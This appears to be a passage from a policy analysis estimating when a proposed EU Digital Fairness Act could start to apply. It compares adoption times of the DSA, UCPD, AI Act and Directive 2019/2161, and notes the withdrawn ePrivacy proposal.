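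The EU could still easily adopt the package's proposals at different times. On 11 April 2018 the Commission proposed the Modernisation Directive and a directive on collective lawsuits by consumer organisations as one package, but the EU adopted the first in November 2019 and the second a year later. This time the CPC revision may move fastest, because BEUC, BusinessEurope and EuroCommerce jointly called for one in May 2025. The present CPC Regulation took about 18½ months to adopt and applied 25 months later. If the new one took equally long, the Commission could not use its new powers until about July 2030.

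### When the new rules could start to apply

The table gives rough estimates based on how long four comparable laws took from proposal to adoption. It adds each period to 11 November 2026, then adds one month for publication and entry into force and the 12 months in Article 40.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Time taken | DFA adopted at the same pace | DFA applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2019/2161 | 11 April 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 19½ months | Late June 2028 | Late July 2029 |
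| DSA | 15 December 2020 | 19 October 2022 | 22 months | Mid-September 2028 | Mid-October 2029 |
| UCPD | 18 June 2003 | 11 May 2005 | Almost 23 months | Early October 2028 | Early November 2029 |
| AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | Almost 38 months | Early January 2030 | Early February 2031 |

The estimate therefore runs from July 2029 to February 2031. The three faster laws took similar lengths of time. At their pace, Parliament and Council would adopt the DFA under the Italian or Latvian presidency, six to ten months before Parliament's last votes in April 2029. At the AI Act's pace, they would not yet have adopted it by the election.

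The DSA is probably the best guide to how long the DFA will take, because it is also a regulation on digital services, went through the same committee and met strong opposition from companies. But the DFA is likely to take somewhat longer, because it also replaces a law that covers nearly all consumer trade, and the same members and officials must also spend time on the KIDS Act.

If Parliament and Council doubled the preparation period to 24 months, every date in the last column would be a year later, and the dates based on the three faster laws would fall in the second half of 2030. That seems more likely than 2029, given how many companies would have to redesign their interfaces. It would still fit the 2030 date cited in the collection by Busch and colleagues.

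A directive would take longer to apply. The UCPD began to apply 31 months after adoption, and Directive 2019/2161 after 30. At the same intervals, a DFA directive would apply between the end of 2030 and May 2031, and later in countries that missed the deadline. The European Commission marked its proposal as relevant to the European Economic Area, so the rules could also apply in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, but only after a separate joint decision.

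The table includes only laws that the EU adopted, so these dates apply only if the negotiations succeed. In January 2017 the Commission proposed to replace the ePrivacy Directive with a regulation, much as it now wants to replace the UCPD. Parliament and Council never agreed on a text, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The ePrivacy Directive is still in force, and the Simplification Directive would amend it.
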